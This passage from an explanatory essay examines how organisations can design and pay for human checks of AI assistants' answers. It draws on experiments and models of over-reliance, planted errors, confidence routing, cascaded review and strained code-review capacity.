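In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua makes the stronger prediction that a more accurate assistant can lower combined accuracy even among people who already use one. In his model, people who make the effort always get the right answer. Suppose a recruiter would accept up to a 10% chance of being wrong to avoid the effort of reading an application. If the machine's advice is 80% likely to be right, the recruiter reads the application and decides correctly, but if the advice is 95% likely to be right, the recruiter accepts it and is wrong 5% of the time.

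Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelancing platform. Each judged 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included mathematics scores, so he knew the right answers.

He randomly assigned recruiters to a perfect assistant, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, or no assistant. Recruiters knew how accurate their assistant was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the assistant, with feedback after each, and then 32 without feedback, which were the only ones counted in the results. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy on top of their hourly rate.

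Recruiters with an assistant that was 75% accurate followed its advice less often than those with one that was 85% accurate. They also spent longer on each application and opened more sections of it. On average, they judged the applications more accurately despite having the worse assistant. Most of this advantage came from more experienced recruiters. They were more willing to go against the advice, which helped when it was often wrong but hurt when it was always right.

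The evidence for the difference in accuracy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Dell’Acqua measured accuracy as the share of right decisions and also on a ten-point scale that took account of the recruiter's confidence. The difference between the two assistants was statistically significant only on the ten-point scale. Recruiters with the 75% assistant may therefore have scored higher partly because they were surer of their right decisions or less sure of their wrong ones.

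Retellings have also exaggerated the result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* in which recruiters with high-quality AI make worse decisions than those with no AI. But in Dell'Acqua's results, recruiters with either imperfect assistant did better on average than those without AI.

Like the worker who knows only the average, these recruiters knew the assistant's overall accuracy. They had only eight practice cases in which to look for a pattern in its errors. The experiment can't show whether recruiters with the 85% assistant would have stayed alert if someone had told them which kinds of application it got wrong.

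### The rising price of an inspection

An employer could encourage checking by paying people for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that this becomes more expensive as the assistant improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls the problem a "human-AI contracting paradox". An employer may give up on checking, or prefer a less reliable machine, even when a person and a good machine together would produce the best results.

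Suppose an employer pays a worker a fixed sum for each right answer, and each uncorrected error costs the employer $50. Checking an answer takes effort that the worker values at 10 cents and always leads to the right answer. A worker who skips the check loses the payment only when the assistant is wrong, so checking is worthwhile for the worker only if the payment multiplied by the assistant's error rate is at least 10 cents.

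| Assistant's answers that are wrong | Payment per right answer needed to motivate checks | Employer's average loss per answer without checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.50 | $10.00 |
| 5% | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| 1% | $10.00 | $0.50 |
| 0.1% | $100.00 | $0.05 |

At an error rate of 1%, a check costs 10 cents in effort and saves the employer 50 cents on average, so it is worth doing. But to get someone to check, the employer would have to pay $10 for every right answer, and the assistant would have got nearly all of those right anyway. It therefore makes sense for the employer to accept the errors. The employer would also be worse off with an assistant that has a 5% error rate than with one that has a 20% error rate, because the payment needed for each right answer would be $2 instead of 50 cents.

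Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay depends linearly on accuracy, the average payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the assistant's error rate. They treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

Even under more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for high accuracy over a whole batch, the payment must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/*p* if workers care only about their average pay. This limit is much weaker, because as the error rate *p* falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out schemes that are far cheaper than a fixed sum per right answer.

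The proofs also assume that pay is never negative. An employer who could fine workers heavily for missing rare errors could spend less to get them to check, but few people would take a job where one missed error could cost them weeks of pay.

### Paying for errors that the employer has planted

Yin and colleagues propose a bonus that doesn't depend on how often the assistant makes mistakes. On a small, random share of tasks for which the employer already knows the right answer, it replaces the assistant's answer with a wrong one. Workers know that some answers have been replaced, but not which ones, and they earn a bonus for each planted error they correct.

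With the figures above, the employer could plant errors in 5% of tasks and pay workers just over $2 for each one they correct. Each check would then earn a worker a little over 10 cents on average, no matter how rarely the assistant itself is wrong. If the assistant's error rate is 1%, the employer spends about 10 cents per answer to avoid an average loss of 50 cents. At 0.1%, the average loss is only 5 cents, so checking costs more than it saves and the employer should let workers stop checking.

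The method works only if planted errors look like real ones. If they are easier to spot, workers will learn to find them and miss the rest. Yin and colleagues suggest using the assistant's past mistakes that people corrected, which resemble its natural errors but may be scarce. Using past mistakes would also place most planted errors in the assistant's weak areas, whereas scattering them evenly would pay people to check answers that are almost always right.

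### Paying people to be seen checking

An employer who can see whether people check, for instance from a record of the pages a reviewer opened, could reward checking directly. When Huang and colleagues added such a reward to their model, at 0.2 per unit of effort, more workers checked, and fewer workers did worse for the employer with the assistant than without it.

For the worker, this reward has the same effect as making each check take 20% less effort. In the example with two halves, it raises accuracy from 83.1% to 84.4% for the worker who knows only the average, which is less than the 85.3% that the informed worker reaches without the reward. With the reward, the informed worker reaches 86.1%.

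The reward leads the poor checker in the earlier table to start checking, but so lightly and with so little skill that accuracy rises only from 65% to 65.6%. Such a worker needs practice at finding errors, or an answer that is easier to check. Huang and colleagues find that training people to check usually costs less than training them to do the task faster, when the aim is to reach the employer's standard. However, they assume that a step up either scale of ability costs the same, and the scales have no natural units.

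A more basic problem is that the model ties rewards to real effort, but an employer can see only signs of it. A reviewer can open a cited page without reading it. Even real effort may achieve little. Recchia's freelancers spent 20 paid minutes researching each answer and became more confident in the wrong ones. Rewarding visible checking therefore solves part of the problem. It can motivate people who are able to check well but have too little reason to, provided the record of their checking is hard to fake. A bonus for finding planted errors is better in this respect because it rewards detection.

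Colleagues may also copy each other's habits. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who could solve tasks alone, accept an assistant's answers or check them. When the simulated people could see others accepting answers unchecked, an index of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making checks visible as well reversed the increase, but the simulation gave visible checking more than three times as much influence as visible acceptance, so the reversal partly reflects that assumption.

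### Errors that people can see coming

According to Wharton's account of Bastani and Cachon's work, organisations do better with a machine that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then focus their checks on the tasks where it is weak. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to leave a task to the machine as a third skill, separate from reviewing its work and from fixing it.

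The payment example shows how much this could save. Suppose again that 1% of the assistant's answers are wrong, but that all the errors fall in a recognisable 5% of tasks. One answer in five is wrong in those tasks, so 50 cents per right answer is enough to motivate a check. The employer needs to pay this only for those tasks, which comes to about 2.5 cents per answer across all the work. If the same errors were scattered unpredictably, the employer would have to pay $10 per right answer.

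## How a designer can weigh accuracy against the cost of checking

An employer who knows which 5% of tasks an assistant tends to get wrong can pay people to check only those. Even those checks may not be worth paying for, depending on how much a wrong answer costs and how much work a check takes.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *V* be the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. Let *c* be the average cost of a check, including the work of redoing answers that look wrong. A designer should ask for a check when

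*V* × (accuracy that the check adds) > *c*

In the earlier example, the person and the assistant are each right 80% of the time overall, but the assistant is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 65% of the time on the other, weaker half. A check adds 0.19 right answers on average in the weak half and 0.0185 in the strong half. If *V* is $20 and *c* is $1, a check is worth about $3.80 in the weak half and 37 cents in the strong half. Checking only the weak half gains about $140 net per 100 answers. Checking everything gains about $108, because the 50 extra checks cost more than they return.

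The table shows how the best choice changes with *V* and *c*. Gains are per 100 answers, compared with accepting everything unchecked.

| Value of a right answer over a wrong one (*V*) | Cost of a check (*c*) | Net gain from checking the weak half | Net gain from checking everything | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1 | −$12 | −$58 | Check nothing |
| $20 | $1 | $140 | $108 | Check the weak half |
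| $100 | $1 | $898 | $940 | Check everything |
| $20 | $0.25 | $177 | $183 | Check everything |
| $20 | $5 | −$61 | −$292 | Check nothing |

The choice depends only on the ratio of *V*, the value of a right answer, to *c*, the cost of a check. Checking the weak half is worthwhile once *V* is about 5.3 times *c*, and checking the strong half is worthwhile only when *V* is more than 54 times *c*. A check that lowers accuracy is never worthwhile, whatever the value of *V*. Checking the strong half would lower accuracy if the person wrongly overrode the machine more often.

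The cost of an error may also differ between the halves. If a wrong answer cost $100 in the strong half and $5 in the weak half, a check would be worth $1.85 in the strong half and 95 cents in the weak half, so a designer should check only the strong half. To decide where to check, a designer therefore needs to know what errors cost as well as where the assistant is weak.

### Why the assistant's solo accuracy misleads

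Developers usually compare versions of an assistant by how accurate each is on its own, but when people check the answers, an update may improve accuracy much less. Suppose an update raises the assistant's accuracy in the weak half from 65% to 75%. Its overall accuracy rises five points, from 80% to 85%, but the pair's accuracy rises only about two.

The update improves the pair's accuracy less than the machine's because people were already correcting many of the errors it removes. In every 100 weak answers, the update removes ten errors. The person would have detected seven and corrected between five and six, so the pair gains only about four right answers.

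The next table adds a different update, which raises the strong half from 95% to 99.5%.

| Version | Assistant alone | Pair, if people check the weak half | Pair, if people check nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 89.5% | 80% |
| Weak half raised to 75% | 85% | 91.6% | 85% |
| Strong half raised to 99.5% | 82.3% | 91.7% | 82.3% |

The update to the weak half looks more than twice as good as the update to the strong half when judged by solo accuracy. But the two updates are worth about the same to people who check the weak half, because nobody was catching errors in the strong half.

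The update to the weak half can also lower combined accuracy, because people have less reason to check a better assistant. If they stop checking, combined accuracy falls from 89.5% before the update to 85% after it. With *V* at $20 and *c* at $1, the update is worth $43 per 100 answers if people keep checking. If they stop, it loses about $40 per 100 answers, even after counting the $50 saved on checks. A standard test of the assistant would show the same five-point improvement whether or not people keep checking.

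### What each option costs and assumes

A designer who has found a weak area has options besides asking people to check it. The table compares six options with *V* at $20 and *c* at $1. Net gains are again per 100 answers, relative to accepting every answer from the original assistant, and exclude the cost of building each option.

| Option | Main costs | Main assumption | Net gain in the example |
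|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the weak area | Testing to find it, and people's checks | People recognise the area and check there | $140 |
| Route by confidence | Data to calibrate the score, and reviewers' time | Low confidence picks out errors that people can correct | $105 if a fifth of the 50 checks go to strong answers |
| Make evidence cheaper to use | Search and citation tools | People still catch as many errors | $165 if a check in the weak half costs 50 cents |
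| Withhold answers in the weak area | People do those tasks from scratch | People are more accurate there than the assistant | $50 if each task costs $2 |
| Repair the weak area | Development and new tests | People keep checking, and errors don't move elsewhere | $183, or $100 if people stop checking |
| Drop checks | The errors that remain | Errors are cheap or rare, or people can't correct them | $0 |

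Making a check cheaper increases the net gain only if the check still catches enough errors. If a 50-cent check catches half of the wrong answers instead of 70%, the net gain drops to $109, less than with the original $1 check. Explanations, for example, helped people check extracted answers faster but also made them miss more errors.

Withholding the assistant's answers does poorly in the table because people lose the right answers along with the wrong ones. It becomes more attractive when seeing a wrong answer stops people from finding the right one, or when people can rarely correct the assistant's errors. A designer can also combine withholding with routing, as in the first round of Jain's fact-checking experiment, where people rated the low-confidence sentences without seeing a verdict.

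Repair has a large one-off cost, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many answers the machine will give. If people keep checking, a $50,000 repair is worth 43 cents per answer and pays for itself after about 116,000 answers. A designer who judged the repair by the machine's solo accuracy would value it at $1 per answer and expect to recover the money after 50,000 answers.

Dropping checks can be the best option even when errors are serious, if people know little that the machine doesn't. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a model in which AI assistance is never the best option when the person's information overlaps heavily with the AI's. As the AI in the model improves, the best option switches directly from the person working alone to the AI working alone.

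### Choosing between automation and assistance

To make these comparisons, a designer needs to know how people will behave under arrangements nobody has tried yet. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way to predict their behavior from one experiment. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the chest X-ray study.

Suppose an AI gives a well-calibrated probability *x* that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *H*(*x*) be the share of statements that people classify correctly after seeing *x*. The designer should let the AI decide when its accuracy is higher than *H*(*x*), and leave the other statements to people.

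The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, whatever the wording or the rest of the system. If so, a designer who has measured *H* once can calculate the results of any rule for choosing which cases to automate and how much of the AI's opinion to show people on the rest. The designer doesn't need a theory of why people trust the AI or how hard they work.

The researchers measured *H* with 1,501 people recruited online, who each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each right answer as well as a chance at $20. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI.

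Those averages combined confident and uncertain cases, where the results differed greatly. People were right 62% of the time when the AI put the probability at 50%, but when it was confident, they would have done better by copying it. The measurements implied that the AI should decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

A second experiment tested five arrangements on new participants. The table also shows the result of letting the AI decide everything. Times are averages over all statements, with those the AI decided counted as zero.

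| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 s |
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 s |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 s |
| AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without it | 74.7% | 16 s |
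| AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 s |

The predictions from the first experiment were all within 1.6 points of these results. The largest miss was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. The statements the AI was sure about were probably somewhat easier for people too, which the method's main assumption doesn't allow for.

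Dividing cases between the AI and people worked better than having either decide all of them. Showing people the AI's probability for their cases made no significant difference, because those probabilities were near 50% and gave them little information.

Leaving the uncertain statements to unaided people added 1.4 percentage points of accuracy over full automation, but took 16 seconds of work per statement. That is about 19 minutes of work for each extra right answer, or a little under $5 at $15 an hour. Under the cost rule, the designer should let the AI decide everything if an extra right answer is worth less than that.

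People failed to improve on the AI's confident answers mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements that participants called definitely true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues modeled how people combine their own information with the AI's. They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would add 1.7 points to accuracy, while getting people to weight the AI's probability properly would add only 0.1. In the X-ray study, by contrast, radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight.

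An August 2026 version of the paper repeats the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right on 86.4% of statements when working alone. The best arrangement would send people 13.9% of statements and add 0.4 points to accuracy, compared with 45.5% and 2.3 points for GPT-4o. Every 100 statements sent to people would add about three right answers, down from five. If checking a statement costs $1, each additional right answer would have to be worth about $35 to justify the work, up from $20.

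No experiment tested people working with the newer model, so the calculation assumes that they would respond to its probabilities as the 2024 participants did to GPT-4o's. The researchers also examined 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. The true value of sending statements to people could therefore be higher or lower than 0.4 points.

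### Using a cheap check to ration an expensive one

A designer can often get an automatic score for an answer before deciding whether to have a person check it. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study when such a score can replace a slower, more reliable check. The score might come from asking a model the same question repeatedly, and the slower check might be a person's inspection.

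For each answer, the system can accept it, reject it or run the expensive check. If the score *w* is calibrated, accepting the answer lets through an error with probability 1 − *w*, and rejecting it discards a right answer with probability *w*. The best policy chooses the option with the lowest expected cost, which produces two thresholds on *w*.

If accepting a wrong answer costs $20, rejecting a right one costs $4, and the expensive check costs $1, the system should accept answers that score above 95%, reject those below 25%, and check the rest. Rejecting a right answer costs little when the model can try again.

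People need to check less when many scores are close to zero or one, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. As with routing, good calibration alone is not enough.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, use a similar rule for a chain of helpers. A small model answers first, a larger one takes over if the small one lacks confidence, and a person receives the questions on which the models remain uncertain. The system minimises

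chance of an uncaught error + λ₁ × computing cost + λ₂ × share of questions sent to a person

Here λ₂ corresponds to *c*/*V*. If a check costs $1 and an error costs $20, λ₂ is 5%, so the system should consult a person whenever the chance of error is above 5%.

Both frameworks treat the expensive check as always right, which overstates the value of most human checks. The person in the running example misses 30% of errors, corrects only 80% of those they catch and rejects some right answers. A $1 check by that person is worth paying for only when the chance of error exceeds about 10.5%.

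Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems and small Sudoku puzzles. In Sudoku, a language model proposed one digit at a time, and the system decided whether to rely on the quick score for that step. The designer sets a target for the share of wrong steps that the system may accept unchecked, and another for the share of right steps it may reject. The table uses the same target for both. Its last column, calculated from the others, compares each row with the one above.

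| Policy | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle | Extra checks for each extra puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 | – |
| 10% target | 39.0% | 1.24 | 23 |
| 5% target | 42.1% | 2.06 | 26 |
| 1% target | 43.1% | 2.87 | 81 |
| Expensive check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 | 223 |

With the 1% target, the system solved nearly as many puzzles as it did with a check on every step, and it used 46% fewer expensive checks. A designer can use the last column to decide how strict a target to set. If a solved puzzle is worth 50 checks, the 5% target is the best of these policies, even though stricter ones solve more puzzles.

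The reduction in checks was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the low-compute score was less decisive. The system solved 60% of them with two compute-intensive checks per problem, while checking every attempt took 2.8 checks per problem and raised the share solved to 63.5%.

The method's guarantees also hold only on average over all answers. A system can meet a 5% target overall while accepting most of the wrong answers in one small weak area. Designers who know of such an area could set separate thresholds for it. Kiyani and colleagues leave question-dependent thresholds to future work.

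### Asking a second person only when the first disagrees with the machine

A designer who doesn't know where the assistant is weak and has no useful confidence score can still use disagreement as a sign of error. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) test a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person, who also works without the AI's advice, decides between the two answers.

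The researchers applied the procedure to ten existing datasets, on subjects including skin lesions, colonoscopies, news headlines, deepfake videos and predictions of rearrest. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. For each case, the researchers paired up people who had judged it without AI and calculated what the procedure would have produced. They compared this with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice.

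The procedure was more accurate in all ten collections, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average). Its advantage came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received the AI's advice changed their minds in 34% of those cases, while an independent second person chose the AI's answer in 71%.

Using an independent second person did worse than showing people the AI's advice when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. In these cases, people who saw the advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time. People often get the same cases wrong as the AI. The independent procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

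It also depends on people having some skill at the task. In 16 further comparisons where the AI explained its advice, the procedure was better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results involved fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time.

To get the extra accuracy, the second person had to judge between 22% and 49% of cases, or about a third on average. Dividing the average gain by that third gives about 0.13 extra right answers per extra judgement, so the procedure is worth using instead of ordinary advice if *V* is more than about 7.5 times the cost of a judgement.

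The procedure compares less well with selective checking when a designer knows the weak area. If all the errors in the running example were independent, the procedure would reach 89.6% accuracy, almost the same as checking the weak half, but it would take 132 full human judgements per 100 answers instead of 50 checks. At $1 per judgement, the net gain would be $60 instead of $140. Using the procedure only in the weak half would raise the gain to about $128.

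Berger and colleagues suggest giving the second role to senior experts, since it takes less of their time. Their evidence comes from five datasets in which the same people judged cases with and without advice. For people of medium skill, the procedure beat AI advice by 9.7 points when the second person was a high performer, but did 3.3 points worse when that person was a low performer. Nobody used the procedure live, so these results do not reflect any drop in effort from people knowing that someone else might settle the case.

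### When reviewers run out of time

The cost rule assumes that a designer can arrange every worthwhile check, but an assistant can produce work faster than an organisation can find people to review it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it.

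The company met the goal after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The change is larger than these percentages suggest, because the total number of pull requests also grew a lot. Roughly nine times as many pull requests as before went through without human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

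It is hard to judge how much harm the loss of human reviews did. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely than expected to follow AI-written code with a fix. The lost reviews may have been worth little, or the AI reviewers may have replaced them well. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects that build up slowly and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which is unusually committed to AI.

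Evidence is mixed on whether open-source projects review AI-assisted code less often. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects from 224 organisations, pull requests with signs of AI use were typically reviewed about eight percentage points less often than others. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review.

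When time is short, checking one answer can mean leaving unchecked another that would benefit more. Suppose reviewers in the running example can check only 50 of every 100 answers. Each check in the strong half, worth 37 cents, then replaces one in the weak half worth $3.79. The designer should rank answers by the value a check adds per minute and have reviewers work down the list until time runs out.

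Reviewers could also work faster, although the software company kept up mainly by letting more changes bypass human review. Doubling the pace helps as long as reviewers still catch more than about 36% of errors, assuming that the weak half has plenty of unchecked answers and false overrides don't increase. Reviewers who approve answers within a few seconds may well catch fewer. He and colleagues advise organisations to set targets for how much code people review and how closely, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

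### Who pays for a check and who gains

The software company's target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the gain to authors but not the extra work for reviewers. Many checks likewise benefit one group while another does the work. Court staff spend time checking a default judgment, and the person being sued benefits if the staff find a defect. A company that tells users to verify its chatbot's answers saves money on its own checks and leaves the work to them.

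The result of the rule can therefore depend on whose costs and gains are counted. Suppose a wrong answer costs a customer $17 and the company $3. In the weak half, a $1 check is worth 57 cents to the company, so the company would drop it. If the customer's loss is also counted, the check is worth $3.79. A designer who wants the best overall result has to include costs that never appear in the company's accounts, and the company may need a reason to care about them, such as liability or a contract that makes it pay for errors.

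Checking an answer once before publication often takes less work than asking every reader to check it. If a tool saves its maker $1 of checking but leaves 1,000 users to spend a minute each checking the same answer, it has increased the total work.

### Measuring the pair and sampling accepted answers

For these calculations, a designer needs the assistant's test results, but also needs to know how accurate people are with and without it, and how both figures vary between kinds of question. The designer should measure this with the people who will do the work, under their usual time pressure, and repeat the measurement after each update to the assistant.

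The errors that people accept are the hardest to measure, because nobody looks at those answers again. An organisation can count how often its staff reject an answer, but a low rate could mean that the assistant is accurate or that the staff have stopped checking. Planting known errors helps to distinguish the two, because the organisation can then count how many of them the staff catch.

Someone has to check a random sample of accepted answers to find out how often they are wrong. Kiyani and colleagues' system does this continuously, sending a small share of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject to a slower, more thorough check and using the results to adjust its thresholds. Without that sample, the quick score could drift until the system accepted almost everything, and no feedback would reveal the mistake. If the system samples 2% of accepted answers, each error it finds represents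 about 50 errors among all accepted answers.

In the running example, a designer can settle the choice with a fairly small sample. With *V* at $20 and *c* at $1, checking the strong half is worthwhile only if more than about 10.5% of its answers are wrong. Ten errors in a sample of 200 would put the true error rate between roughly 2% and 9%, so the designer could leave that half unchecked.

The people who check the sample have to be more accurate than the routine reviewers. In those 200 answers, an ordinary reviewer would catch about seven of the ten errors and wrongly flag nine or ten right answers, which would make the error rate look much higher than it is. Having two experts judge each answer independently and then discuss their disagreements would cost more, but only for the sample.

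A sample large enough to estimate average accuracy can still miss a weak area. If the 200 answers cover 20 kinds of question equally, each kind has only ten answers, and an assistant that fails on a third of one kind would make just three or four errors there. A designer can start with a broad sample and then draw more answers from any kind of question where errors seem to cluster.
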